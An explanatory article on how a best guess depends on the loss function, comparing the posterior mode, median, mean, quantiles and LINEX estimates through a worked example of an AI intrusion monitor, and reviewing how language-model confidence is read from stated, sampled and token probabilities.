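# The most probable value or the least costly one: how AI systems choose a best guess

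## What a best guess summarises

A best guess, which statisticians call a point estimate, is a single value reported for a quantity that is not known exactly. A forecaster gives one temperature for tomorrow, and an AI system usually answers a question of fact with one number or one name. The true value could normally be any of a spread of possibilities, some more probable than others, and there are several defensible ways to choose one. One is to report the most probable value, and another is to report the value whose errors would do the least harm on average. These two values are the same when the spread is symmetrical around a single peak and errors in either direction are equally harmful. They can differ widely when the spread is lopsided, when errors in one direction do more harm, or when an answer that is close but not exact still earns credit.

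### The distribution behind the guess

The posterior distribution is the spread of probabilities a reasoner gives to the possible values of an unknown after taking the evidence into account. Bayes's rule multiplies the probability each value had before the evidence came in by how probable the evidence would be if that value were the true one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In an example from an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on Bayesian inference, an unknown can be 1, 2 or 3, and after an observation these values have probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The lecturer points out that one could stop at this distribution, and that choosing a "best guess" is a further step. One rule picks the most probable value, 2, and another takes the average, 2.2, a difference hardly anyone would care about in this case.

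It is easy to build a case where people would care. Suppose an AI system monitors a company's network, and an operator asks how many machines an intruder controls. The system has read the logs and gives these probabilities:

| Machines controlled | Probability | Running total | Machines × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
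| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The example is lopsided because of the jump from 3 to 10. An intruder with an administrator's password, for instance, might take over a whole group of machines at once.

The posterior mode, also called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, is the most probable value, here 0. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, every exact value has probability zero, so the mode is the value at which the density curve peaks.

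The posterior median is the value with half the probability on either side. Five separate values rarely split into exact halves, so by convention the median is the first value where the running total reaches 0.5, which here is 1. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, and it is found the same way. The median is the 0.5 quantile, and in this example the 0.75 quantile is 3 and the 0.9 quantile is 10.

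The posterior mean is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities. It is the sum of the last column, 2.75.

Three monitoring systems could report 0 (the mode), 1 (the median) and 2.75 (the mean) from the same table. An operator who received all three numbers would probably conclude that the systems had read the logs differently, when they had only summarised the table differently. Each summary leaves out different information. The mode doesn't show that the system puts 0.60 on the intruder controlling at least one machine, and the mean isn't a possible number of machines. If the worst case were 100 machines instead of 10, with the same probability, the mean would rise to 20.75, while the mode and the median would stay the same.

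The mode also depends on how finely the question divides the possibilities. The system's most probable answer is "none" when it is asked for a number, but "yes" when it is asked whether the intruder controls anything.

Choosing among the summaries requires a loss function, which is not in the table. A loss function is a rule that gives the penalty for reporting one value when another is true. The expected loss of a report is its average penalty, weighted by the posterior probabilities. Suppose the system reports 3 and the loss is one unit for every machine by which the report misses. The report misses by 3, 2, 1, 0 or 7 machines depending on the truth, so its expected loss is 1.20 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0 + 1.40 = 3.05. Under zero-one loss, which is 0 for the exact answer and 1 for every other answer, however close, the same report has an expected loss of 0.90, because it has a 0.10 chance of being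 exactly right. The report with the lowest expected loss is the Bayes estimate for that loss function. Depending on the loss function, it may be the mode, the median, the mean or some other value.

### Where a language model's distribution can be read

The example gives the probabilities, but with a real language model someone has to extract them, and there is more than one place to get them from.

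A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A separate procedure then chooses one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses that the model outputs a whole distribution at each step, and that picking a token from it is a separate decision problem with its own loss function.

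*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) sorts the ways of measuring a model's confidence into three main groups, using the film *Fight Club* as an example.

- **Stated probabilities.** The researcher asks how confident the model is that David Fincher directed the film, and takes a reply of "75%" at face value.
- **Repeated samples.** The researcher asks who directed it 100 times over. If 95 replies name Fincher, the inferred confidence is about 95%. If 40 name him and the rest divide between Quentin Tarantino and Sofia Coppola, it is about 40%.
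- **Token probabilities.** The researcher asks the model to mark the claim true or false, and reads off the probability it gives to the token "True" before any token is chosen.

For the intruder question, the operator could ask the monitoring system to write out the table, ask it the question 100 times and count the answers, or look at the probabilities of "0", "1", "2", "3" and "10" at the point where the answer begins.

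Samples also depend on settings the user controls, mainly temperature. For a one-token answer, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so T = 1 changes nothing. At T = 0.5 the intruder probabilities become roughly 0.63, 0.09, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.16. The mode is still 0, since temperature never changes the order of the options, but the median falls from 1 to 0 and the mean from 2.75 to about 1.95, even though the evidence about the network is the same. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, with no truncation of the less probable tokens. They add that even under those settings nobody has given a positive account of why the spread of answers should track the model's confidence, if it has any.

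### Greedy decoding and majority votes both report a mode

Users mostly see one answer and no distribution, and two common ways of producing that answer both come down to the mode.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at each step. If the answer to the intruder question is a single token, there is only one step, and the output is whichever number has the highest probability. That is 0, every time, at a probability of 0.40. (With longer outputs the most probable text and the most probable answer can differ.)

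Majority voting, which the literature calls self-consistency, is for questions where the model reasons before answering. The system samples many chains of reasoning, keeps only the final answer from each, and returns the most frequent one. Many different chains can end in the same answer, so an answer's probability is the total probability of all the chains that end in it, as *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) sets out. There are far too many chains to add up directly, so the answer's share of the samples serves as an estimate. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) explains that, by the law of large numbers, each answer's share approaches its probability under the model as the samples accumulate, so the winner of the vote approaches the most probable answer. For a finite sample, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) likewise defines the rule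 as choosing the answer with the largest estimated probability after unreadable outputs are removed.

"Majority" here means only the largest share of the samples. *Slim-SC* (2025) notes that an answer with a probability below one half still tends to win if it is more probable than each of its rivals. In the intruder example, 0 has a probability of 0.40 and its nearest competitor has 0.20. Sampling noise matters less as the number of samples grows. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the variance of an estimated share as p(1 − p)/n for an answer of probability p and n samples. With 100 samples, the share of zeros would have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points around 40%, so 0 would nearly always win.

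Those 100 samples would also contain good estimates of the median and the mean. The vote discards them.

### Why the readings disagree

Stated probabilities, samples and token probabilities often give different tables, so it matters which one the operator uses. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters that found a persistent gap between the confidence recoverable from token probabilities and the confidence expressed in words, with the verbal estimates less reliable and more prone to overconfidence.

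Neither a model's stated confidence nor its token probability is a fixed property of the model. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions, for 20 combinations in all. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. The same answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Kim and Kang also compared stated and token confidence by how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one. Changing the text reversed which measure did better in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only statistically clear reversals.

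Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. A plausible partial explanation is that a model given only a question may be about to write a full sentence, so a short answer gets little probability even when the sentence would have contained it. Kim and Kang do not attribute the effect to any single element of the prompt.

Stated confidence was also unstable in the same experiments. On one set of questions, replacing one accepted form of a correct answer with the dataset's preferred form raised the model's stated confidence by 0.114. Across all four sets, its stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for a correct answer than for a plausible wrong one.

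### Whether token probabilities are beliefs about the world

A more basic explanation for the disagreement is that the readings measure different things. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) makes this case with a biased coin that lands heads more often than tails. A model that continues a sentence about the toss will produce "heads" about as often as similar text does, and people do not write about coins in proportion to how coins land. A model told to predict the toss should say "heads" every time, because that makes it right most often. Only a probability that the model states in its answer is an estimate of how the coin lands. The three tasks therefore have different correct distributions over the same two words.

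Wagner and Abend apply the point to Hu and Levy's well-known finding, which *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) relies on, that a model's replies diverge from its own token probabilities when researchers ask it to judge language. One test item continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are". Hu and Levy expected a perfect model to give the same probabilities whether it continues the phrase or answers a question about which word is most likely to follow. Wagner and Abend reply that the two should differ, because the continuation should match how often each word follows the phrase in text, while the answer to the question should almost always be "are".

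On this analysis, token probabilities match the probabilities of events only if the model's estimate is correct and the model chooses its answers at random in proportion to that estimate. Training that rewards exact answers works against the second condition. In the intruder example, a system that answers in proportion to its probabilities would be exactly right 25.5% of the time, while a system that always says 0 would be right 40% of the time. Such training therefore pushes the probability of the token "0" towards 1. Almost all repeated samples would then be 0, and neither the token probabilities nor the samples would show the 0.60 probability of an intrusion. The samples would still give the correct mode, but their median and mean would be 0 as well.

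Text frequencies can distort even the mode. Wagner and Abend cite evidence that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Incident reports could have a similar bias, since people write them mostly when an intruder has got in.

Aboulalaâ reaches the same conclusion from the mathematics of training. The standard training objective rewards accurate probabilities for which token, or piece of text, comes next. A model can be accurate about that while giving high probability to a false statement that people often write. A token probability of 0.7 is "an estimated token frequency, not a degree of belief in a proposition". Later training on human preferences concentrates probability on fewer tokens without a matching gain in accuracy. Keeling and Street are more cautious. They think it plausible that language models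 have degrees of confidence, but they find the current evidence inconclusive and are unclear how to get from token probabilities to confidence in a claim.

Wagner and Abend's remedy is to have the model state its probabilities outright. They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that claims given an 80% probability, for example, do not come true 80% of the time, but they think better training could fix this.

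Kim and Kang's measurements support only half of this. In the prompt that produced the answers, the average token score exceeded the share of correct answers in all 20 combinations, which is the overconfidence we would expect if Wagner and Abend are right. But in that same prompt, token scores were more useful than stated confidence. They ranked a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time, against 70% for stated confidence, and their average calibration error was smaller, 0.31 against 0.43. The models were small and the questions short, so larger systems may behave differently. Still, a token probability can be decent evidence that an answer is right without being a belief about the world, provided somebody has checked it against outcomes under the prompt in use. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another.

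## How the cost of error changes the estimate

### Gauss's change of principle

The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss justified the method of least squares twice, first by the most probable value and later by the size of the expected errors. Least squares reconciles conflicting measurements by choosing the value that minimizes the sum of the squared discrepancies. Adrien-Marie Legendre had published it in 1805 as a practical rule, with no argument from probability.

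Gauss first justified least squares in 1809, in a book on the orbits of planets and comets. As Sheynin recounts in *C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares* (2014), Gauss took it as an axiom that the arithmetic mean of many observations is the most probable value of the thing observed, or very close to it. He also treated every value as equally probable before the observations came in. He then worked out which law of error would make the axiom true and arrived at the normal distribution, or bell curve, in which an error of size e has a density proportional to exp(−h²e²), where h measures the precision of the observations. The joint density of independent errors is the product of their separate densities. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so this product is largest when the sum of the squared errors is smallest, which is the least-squares criterion.

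Gauss later acknowledged that the weak point was the reliance on one particular law of error. He published a replacement argument in two parts, which the bibliography *Carl Friedrich Gauss* dates to February 1821 and February 1823. It began with the "mean error to be feared", whose square is the average squared error, now called the variance. He showed that least squares gives the smallest variance of any estimate that is a weighted sum of the observations and is right on average. The errors must be independent, average zero and have equal variance, but they need not be normal. This result is now called the Gauss-Markov theorem, and *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026) points out that it applies to small samples too. Gauss also changed his term for the estimates, from "most probable" in 1809 to "most plausible" in 1823.

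Gauss gave a further reason, which he said he had not mentioned in public, in a letter to the astronomer Friedrich Bessel on 28 February 1839. Sheynin's *Theory of Probability and Statistics as Exemplified in Short Dictums* (2021) reproduces the German. Gauss thought it less important to find the value with the greatest probability, which is infinitely small anyway, than the value that gives whoever relies on it "das am wenigsten nachtheilige Spiel", the least disadvantageous game. In his notation, if f(x) is the probability of the value x, the value a to report is the one that minimizes the integral of f(x)F(x − a) over all values of x, where F is always positive and grows in a suitable way as the error grows.

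In modern terms, F is a loss function, and the value Gauss recommends reporting is the Bayes estimate. The letter is closer to the modern idea than the treatise of 1823 because it averages over the possible values of the unknown. The treatise holds the unknown fixed and averages over the errors that the observations might have contained. The letter also leaves F unspecified. Gauss had already admitted that he chose squaring partly for convenience, and that any other even power would have served. The French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé objected in 1853 that a formula Gauss needed fails for the other powers, though Sheynin doubts that this shows Gauss was mistaken.

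Few readers followed Gauss. In *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares* (2014), Sheynin says the 1823 text was so difficult that textbook writers repeated the 1809 argument instead. Henri Poincaré found it "rather strange" ("assez étrange") that Gauss had rejected his own first proof. It probably also mattered that both justifications lead to least squares and so produce the same numbers, which gave an astronomer computing an orbit no practical reason to care which was right.

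### Deriving the mode, the median and the mean

Other loss functions do change the estimate. The standard results are easiest to derive for a quantity with separate possible values, such as the number of machines in the intruder example, which is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 10 with probabilities 0.40, 0.15, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20.

Under zero-one loss, the expected loss of reporting a is 1 − p(a), where p(a) is the probability that a is the true value. This loss is smallest when p(a) is largest, so the Bayes estimate is the mode.

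Under absolute loss, the loss is the number of machines by which the report misses. When the system raises its report from a to a + 1, the loss grows by one if the truth is a or less and shrinks by one if the truth is a + 1 or more. Let R(a) be the probability that the truth is a or less. The expected loss then changes by R(a) − (1 − R(a)), which is 2R(a) − 1. This is negative as long as R(a) is below one half, so the system should keep raising its report until R(a) reaches one half, which happens at the median. In the intruder example, going from 0 to 1 lowers the expected loss by 0.20 and going from 1 to 2 raises it by 0.10, so the best report is 1.

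Under squared loss, the cost is the square of the miss. Let m be the posterior mean and Y the true value. The miss Y − a is the sum of Y − m and m − a, so its square is

(Y − m)² + 2(Y − m)(m − a) + (m − a)².

The first term averages to the posterior variance, which does not depend on the reported value a. The middle term averages to zero because Y − m does. The last term reaches its minimum of zero when a = m, so the Bayes estimate is the posterior mean.

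The expected losses in the intruder example are as follows.

| Report | Zero-one loss | Absolute loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.60** | 2.75 | 21.65 |
| 1 | 0.85 | **2.55** | 17.15 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 2.65 | 14.65 |
| 2.75 | 1.00 | 2.95 | **14.09** |
| 3 | 0.90 | 3.05 | 14.15 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 7.25 | 66.65 |

The mean is the worst possible report under zero-one loss because it is certain to be wrong. The second-best report under zero-one loss is 10, which is the worst in the table under absolute and squared loss. Reporting the mode is 8% worse than giving the best report if the operator's loss is absolute, and 54% worse if it is squared. If the report has to be a whole number, the best one under squared loss is 3, the whole number nearest to the mean.

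### When each unit of underestimate costs more

All three losses penalize overestimating by two machines as much as underestimating by two, but an operator may consider one error worse than the other. If the report is too low, a compromised machine stays connected, and if it is too high, somebody takes a clean machine offline for an afternoon.

Suppose each unit of underestimate costs u and each unit of overestimate costs o. The argument for the median needs only one change. Raising the report from a to a + 1 adds o to the cost if the truth is a or less, and saves u if the truth is higher. The expected loss therefore changes by

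o × R(a) − u × (1 − R(a)) = (u + o) × R(a) − u.

This is negative as long as the running total R(a) is below u/(u + o). The best report is therefore the first value at which R(a) reaches that fraction, the u/(u + o) quantile. When the two costs are equal, the fraction is one half and the best report is again the median.

If an underestimate costs three times as much per machine as an overestimate, the fraction is 3/4, and the 0.75 quantile of the intruder example is 3. At nine to one the fraction is 9/10 and the report is 10. The full set of answers depends on where the running total jumps:

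| Cost of an underestimate relative to an overestimate | Best report |
|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.67 to 1.22 | 1 |
| 1.22 to 2.33 | 2 |
| 2.33 to 4 | 3 |
| Above 4 | 10 |

At a ratio of exactly 4, every report from 3 to 10 has the same expected loss. An operator who thinks the ratio is "about four" therefore can't use the rule to choose between 3 and 10, and would do better to look at the whole table of probabilities. At higher ratios the exact value hardly matters, since 5 to 1 and 500 to 1 both give 10. In the first row, a system that reports the mode, 0, gives the same answer as one that treats an overestimate as at least one and a half times as bad as an underestimate, which is an odd weighting for an intrusion monitor.

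The rule does not require costs to rise in a straight line with the number of machines. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) gives the general form of loss for which a quantile is the best report. The miss can be measured on any scale g that never decreases as the quantity increases. The loss is then u times the gap between g(truth) and g(report) for an underestimate, and o times that gap for an overestimate. For example, measuring misses in orders of magnitude changes the size of the losses but not the best report. In the derivation, the new scale multiplies the possible cost and the possible saving of each step by the same amount.

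### A loss that rises exponentially on one side

The quantile rule assumes that the ratio between the two costs is the same for small and large misses. It often isn't. Missing one compromised machine might cost a few files, while missing seven could cost the whole network, even though taking seven clean machines offline is still only seven times the nuisance of taking one. LINEX loss, short for linear-exponential, describes this kind of situation. If d is the shortfall, meaning the truth minus the report, the loss is

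exp(kd) − kd − 1,

where k is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost of underestimates rises. For a large shortfall the exponential term dominates. For a large overestimate d is negative, the exponential term almost vanishes, and the loss is close to a straight line. For very small misses in either direction the loss is close to k²d²/2, which is ordinary squared loss multiplied by a constant.

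With k = 0.5, the loss from underestimating by one machine is 1.4 times the loss from overestimating by one. The ratio rises to 3.9 for an error of four machines and to about 36 for an error of ten.

To find the best report, write E[...] for an average over the posterior. The expected loss of reporting a is

exp(−ka) × E[exp(kY)] − k(m − a) − 1.

Its slope as a increases is k − k × exp(−ka) × E[exp(kY)], which is zero when exp(ka) equals E[exp(kY)]. The LINEX estimate is therefore

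a = (1/k) × ln E[exp(kY)].

In the intruder example, this gives an estimate of 3.56 for k = 0.1, 6.88 for k = 0.5 and 8.39 for k = 1. The estimate approaches the mean, 2.75, as k shrinks towards zero, and the worst case, 10, as k grows. At k = 0.5, the ten-machine case accounts for about 95% of the average inside the logarithm, although its probability is only 0.20.

For a normal posterior with mean m and variance s², the average E[exp(kY)] equals exp(km + k²s²/2), and the estimate simplifies to

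a = m + ks²/2.

The system should report the mean plus a safety margin proportional to the variance. For a normal posterior, the quantile rule also adds a margin to the mean, but that margin is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The two margins therefore shrink at different rates as evidence comes in. Suppose one measurement leaves a variance of 16, there was no useful information beforehand, and further measurements are independent and equally precise. After four measurements in total, the variance is 4 and the standard deviation has fallen from 4 to 2, so the first margin is a quarter of its original size and the second is half.

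| Measurements | Variance | LINEX margin (k = 0.5) | Quantile margin (3 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.00 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.35 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

LINEX loss gives a more cautious estimate than the quantile rule after one measurement and a less cautious one after sixteen. Once the posterior is narrow, only small errors are likely, and LINEX loss is nearly symmetrical for small errors. Under the quantile rule, a small underestimate still carries three times the loss of an equal overestimate.

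With a normal posterior, the margin shrinks when the variance falls, but in other cases new evidence doesn't always reduce the variance. In the intruder example, a log entry that raised the probability of ten machines from 0.20 to 0.40, and scaled the other probabilities down in proportion, would raise the variance from about 14.1 to 20.4. The LINEX estimate at k = 0.5 would also rise, from 6.88 to about 8.21, mostly because the mean would be higher. The formula also has a limit. If the posterior has a heavy upper tail, E[exp(kY)] can be infinite, and then no finite report has a finite expected loss. Anyone using LINEX loss for the damage from a rare disaster would first have to check that this expectation is finite.

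### When the choice makes no difference

In the common case where the posterior is symmetrical with a single peak at its centre, the mode, the median and the mean are the same number. That number is also the best estimate under any loss that depends only on the size of the error and never decreases as the error grows.

Gneiting separates two properties covered by the phrase "symmetric loss". A loss has "prediction error form" if it depends only on the difference between the report and the truth. It is symmetric if swapping the report and the truth leaves it unchanged. The centre of a symmetrical posterior with a single peak is guaranteed to be the best report only if the loss has both properties. For example, a quantity might be 1, 5 or 9 with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the loss might be the squared difference between the logarithms of the report and the truth. This loss is symmetric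 but lacks prediction error form, and the best report is about 3.87 even though the posterior is centred on 5.

An all-or-nothing loss is a fixed amount when the miss exceeds some width and zero otherwise. The best report under such a loss is the middle of the window that captures the most probability. If the posterior is symmetrical and single-peaked, sliding the window away from the centre replaces more probable values with less probable ones, so the centre is best whatever the width. Any loss that depends only on the size of the miss and never falls as the miss grows is a sum of all-or-nothing losses of different widths. Gneiting proves that when losses share a best report, their sum has the same best report, so the centre is best under these losses too.

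Under losses such as absolute and squared loss, where each further unit of error adds at least as much loss as the one before, the center of a symmetrical posterior is the best estimate even if the posterior has more than one peak. Suppose the truth is 0 with probability 0.45, 5 with probability 0.10 and 10 with probability 0.45. The median and mean are both 5, so 5 is the best estimate under either loss. The modes are 0 and 10, so a reporter using zero-one loss would have to pick one of those extremes.

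The expected losses must also be finite. Gneiting calls a loss "consistent" for a summary, such as the mean, if reporting that summary always gives the lowest expected loss, and "strictly consistent" if no other report does equally well. Squared loss is strictly consistent for the mean only among distributions with a finite average square. The Cauchy distribution is symmetrical, with a single peak and very heavy tails. Its median and mode are at its centre, but it has no mean, and every report has an infinite expected squared loss.

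Gauss's first argument met all of these conditions. A normal law of error and equal prior probabilities give a normal posterior, whose peak is also its mean, so changing his principle could not have changed the answer in his original case. The intruder example doesn't meet the conditions because its posterior is lopsided. The quantile and LINEX margins in the previous table arise because those losses don't meet the conditions, although the posterior does.

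### Asymmetric losses that leave the mean in place

A loss can cost more in one direction than the other without moving the best report away from the mean. The losses with this property are called Bregman losses. To build one, take any smooth curve φ that bends upwards, and draw the straight line that touches it at the report a. The loss is the vertical gap between the curve and the line at the true value y:

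φ(y) − φ(a) − φ′(a)(y − a),

where φ′(a) is the slope of the curve at a. If φ(x) = x², the gap is (y − a)², which is squared loss. Other curves give lopsided losses. One of them, from a family that Gneiting credits to Patton, is

y × ln(y/a) − y + a.

If the truth is 10, this loss is 1.93 for a report of 5 and 0.95 for a report of 15, so an underestimate of five produces about twice the loss of an overestimate of five. The best report is still the mean, m, although the reasoning behind the quantile rule might suggest a report well above it. The expected loss changes with the report, a, at a rate of 1 − m/a, which is zero exactly when a = m. In the intruder example, the best report is therefore still 2.75.

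The best report depends on how a small change in it affects the loss. Raising a report slightly changes any Bregman loss in proportion to φ″(a) × (a − y), where φ″(a) measures how sharply the curve bends at a. This factor is the same whether the truth lies above or below the report. With the loss above and a report of 5, a small increase lowers the loss if the truth is 10 by as much as it raises the loss if the truth is 0. The possible decreases and increases balance where the misses average out to zero, which is at the mean. Under the quantile rule's loss, a small increase lowers the loss by u per unit if the truth is higher and raises it by o per unit if the truth is lower, and the difference between u and o moves the estimate.

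The mathematician Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that Bregman losses are essentially the only ones for which the mean is the best report. Gneiting's version requires the loss to be zero for a correct report, never negative, and smooth enough that its slope changes continuously as the report varies, except possibly where the report is correct. Savage also showed that squared loss, up to a constant multiple, is the only symmetric Bregman loss and the only one that depends solely on the difference between the report and the truth. Every other Bregman loss therefore penalizes some errors of the same size differently.

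The result also covers probabilities, because the probability of an event is the mean of a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Proper scoring rules for yes-or-no events therefore take the Bregman form too. A designer can make such a score penalize understated probabilities more heavily without giving anyone a reason to overstate them, which matters when the event is a rare failure.

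### Weighting errors by how serious the case is

Conversely, a loss function can penalize overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, whatever the true value is, and still move the best estimate far from the mean.

Suppose the operator cares about accuracy in proportion to the number of machines the intruder controls. The penalty is then the squared error multiplied by the true number, Y. For any given Y, overestimating by two carries the same penalty as underestimating by two. The best report is the average of Y² divided by the average of Y. In the intruder example, this is 21.65 / 2.75, or about 7.87.

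A general theorem from Gneiting explains the jump. Multiplying a loss by a weight that depends only on the true value gives the same best report as keeping the original loss, multiplying the probabilities by that weight, and rescaling them to add up to 1. If the weight is the number of machines, the probability of an untouched network falls from 0.40 to 0, and the probability of ten machines rises from 0.20 to about 0.73. The mean number of machines under these altered probabilities is 7.87. So an operator who doesn't know the loss can't tell from the report whether the system thought ten machines very likely, or thought them fairly unlikely and gave that case extra weight.

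A weight can also pull the estimate down. Absolute percentage error, a popular way of scoring business forecasts, divides the error by the true value, which gives small outcomes extra weight. Suppose sales will be 30 with probability 0.60 and 10 with probability 0.40. Both the mode and the median are 30. A forecast of 30 has an expected percentage error of 80%, because it is 200% too high whenever sales are 10. A forecast of 10 has an expected percentage error of 40%, so a forecaster judged by this measure should choose 10. In two surveys that Gneiting cites, from 2006 and 2007, 45% and 44% of respondents in businesses and organisations used this measure, while 6% and 9% used squared error. Some of those firms were presumably rewarding low forecasts without intending to.

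### Scoring a guess when nobody has named the loss

Gneiting simulated forecasters who had to give a single number for a volatile asset price before learning how it would be scored. The price's distribution was skewed towards high values. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the prices and always reported the true mean, while an "optimist" always said 5 and a "pessimist" always said 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. On absolute error, the pessimist narrowly beat the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. The optimist won on error relative to the forecast.

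The best summary to report depended on the score. A fourth forecaster, who had the statistician's knowledge but also knew the scoring rule in advance, reported the median when the score was absolute error. The median was less than half the mean, and reporting it lowered the average error to 0.86. The pessimist's narrow win over the statistician was therefore not evidence of better knowledge. The pessimist always guessed near zero, and the best report under absolute error happened to be low too.

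Gneiting concludes that the person asking for a forecast should either disclose the loss in advance or name the summary they want and score it with a loss that is consistent for that summary. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2023), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, give actuaries the same advice. In their example, they model the cost of 82,017 workers' compensation claims, where a few very expensive claims pull the mean far above the median. They choose the mean as their target because an insurer needs it to set adequate prices, and because the average of the predicted means estimates the average cost across a portfolio. The same reasoning would apply to a firm that watched 100 networks, each with the probabilities of the intruder example. The expected total is 275 compromised machines, while the medians add up to 100 and the modes to 0.

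Gneiting shows that some summaries have no strictly consistent loss. The best-known example is conditional value-at-risk, which banks use to measure the average outcome in, say, the worst 5% of cases. An operator could reasonably ask a monitoring system for that number, but couldn't check the answers by averaging a penalty over past cases, as they could with a mean or a quantile.

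## What credit for near misses does to the estimate

Under zero-one loss, a report that misses by one machine scores no better than a report that misses by ten. Many real scoring schemes give near-miss credit, which is full or partial reward for an answer that is wrong but close to the truth. A quiz might accept any date within a year of the right one, and an operator told "one" when the intruder controls two machines will still look for the intruder. Credit is the negative of loss, so the Bayes estimate is the report with the highest expected credit.

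### Being off by one in the intruder example

Suppose the monitoring system gets full credit for any report within one machine of the true number. A report of 0 then earns credit if the true number is 0 or 1, which has a probability of 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. A report of 1 earns credit if the true number is 0, 1 or 2, which has a probability of 0.70, so the best report moves from 0 to 1.

When near misses earn partial credit, the best guess depends on how much credit they earn. Let c be the credit for being off by one, where an exact answer earns 1. The expected credit is 0.40 + 0.15c for a report of 0 and 0.15 + 0.55c for a report of 1. The second is larger when 0.40c exceeds 0.25, so the best guess changes from 0 to 1 only when c is above 0.625.

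| Report | Exact answers only | Half credit for off by one | Full credit for off by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.40** | **0.475** | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.425 | **0.70** |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.275 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An operator who gives half credit for near misses should therefore get the same report as one who gives none. The threshold is high because 0 and 1 are near misses for each other, so the only new thing that a report of 1 can earn is credit when the truth is 2. If p(0), p(1) and p(2) are the three probabilities, the threshold is

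(p(0) − p(1)) / (p(0) − p(1) + p(2)).

If 2 were impossible, the threshold would be 1, and no amount of partial credit would make 1 the better report.

Near-miss credit moves the report towards the values around which the most probability is concentrated. The move from 0 to 1 happens for this reason and not because missing an intrusion is dangerous, though it can look like caution. If the probability were 0.40 for 3 machines, 0.15 each for 2 and 1, and 0.10 for 0, the same credit would lower the report from 3 to 2.

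Neither report reflects the 0.20 probability of ten machines. Both get no credit if the truth is 10, and both would stay the same if the worst case were a thousand machines. A high cost of underestimation has the opposite effect, moving the report to 10 once an underestimate costs more than four times as much as an overestimate. Suppose we vary the probability of ten machines and scale the other probabilities in proportion. Under zero-one loss, 10 becomes the best report when its probability exceeds 0.33. Full credit for being off by one raises that threshold to 0.47, because the small numbers gain credit from their neighbours and 10 has none. If underestimates cost nine times as much as overestimates, the threshold is 0.10.

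Widening the tolerance doesn't help much. With full credit for being within two machines, reports of 1 and 2 tie at 0.80, and the ten-machine case still doesn't affect the choice. It first matters at a tolerance of five, when a report of 5 is certain to earn full credit because it is within five of every possible number. The operator learns nothing about the network from that report.

Near-miss credit can also be a poor way to compare two systems that are both wrong. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2018) calls a loss order-sensitive if moving a report toward the best report, without passing it, never raises the expected loss. Absolute loss has this property, but full credit for being off by one does not. The best report is 1, yet a report of 5 has an expected credit of 0 and a report of 10 has 0.20. A monitor that always reported 10 would therefore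 score better than one that always reported 5, even though 10 is farther from 1.

### A fixed tolerance for a continuous quantity

Zero-one loss needs some tolerance when the quantity is continuous. Without it, every report has zero probability of being exactly right, so every report has a loss of 1 and none scores better than another.

Giving full credit for any report within w of the truth corresponds to an all-or-nothing loss, so the best report, a, is again the midpoint of the interval of width 2w that holds the most probability. Sliding the interval slightly to the right gains probability in proportion to the density at its right end and loses it in proportion to the density at its left end. At the best position the two densities are equal, unless the interval has reached the edge of the possible values.

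As an example, suppose faults in a server come at random, at an average rate of one a week, and someone asks how many weeks will pass before the second fault. The density at y weeks is y × exp(−y). Its mode is 1, its median about 1.68 and its mean 2. Setting the densities at the two ends equal gives

a = w × (exp(2w) + 1) / (exp(2w) − 1).

| Tolerance (weeks) | Best report (weeks) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 |
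| 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2.07 |

With a small tolerance, the best report is practically the mode, but with a tolerance of two weeks it is above the mean. The reason is the lower limit at zero rather than the long upper tail. If a wide interval were centred on a low value, part of it would cover negative times, which are impossible.

For every continuous density with a single peak, the report converges to the mode as w shrinks to zero. An interval that misses the peak can always gain probability by sliding towards it, so the best interval contains the peak, and its midpoint, which is the report, is at most w away.

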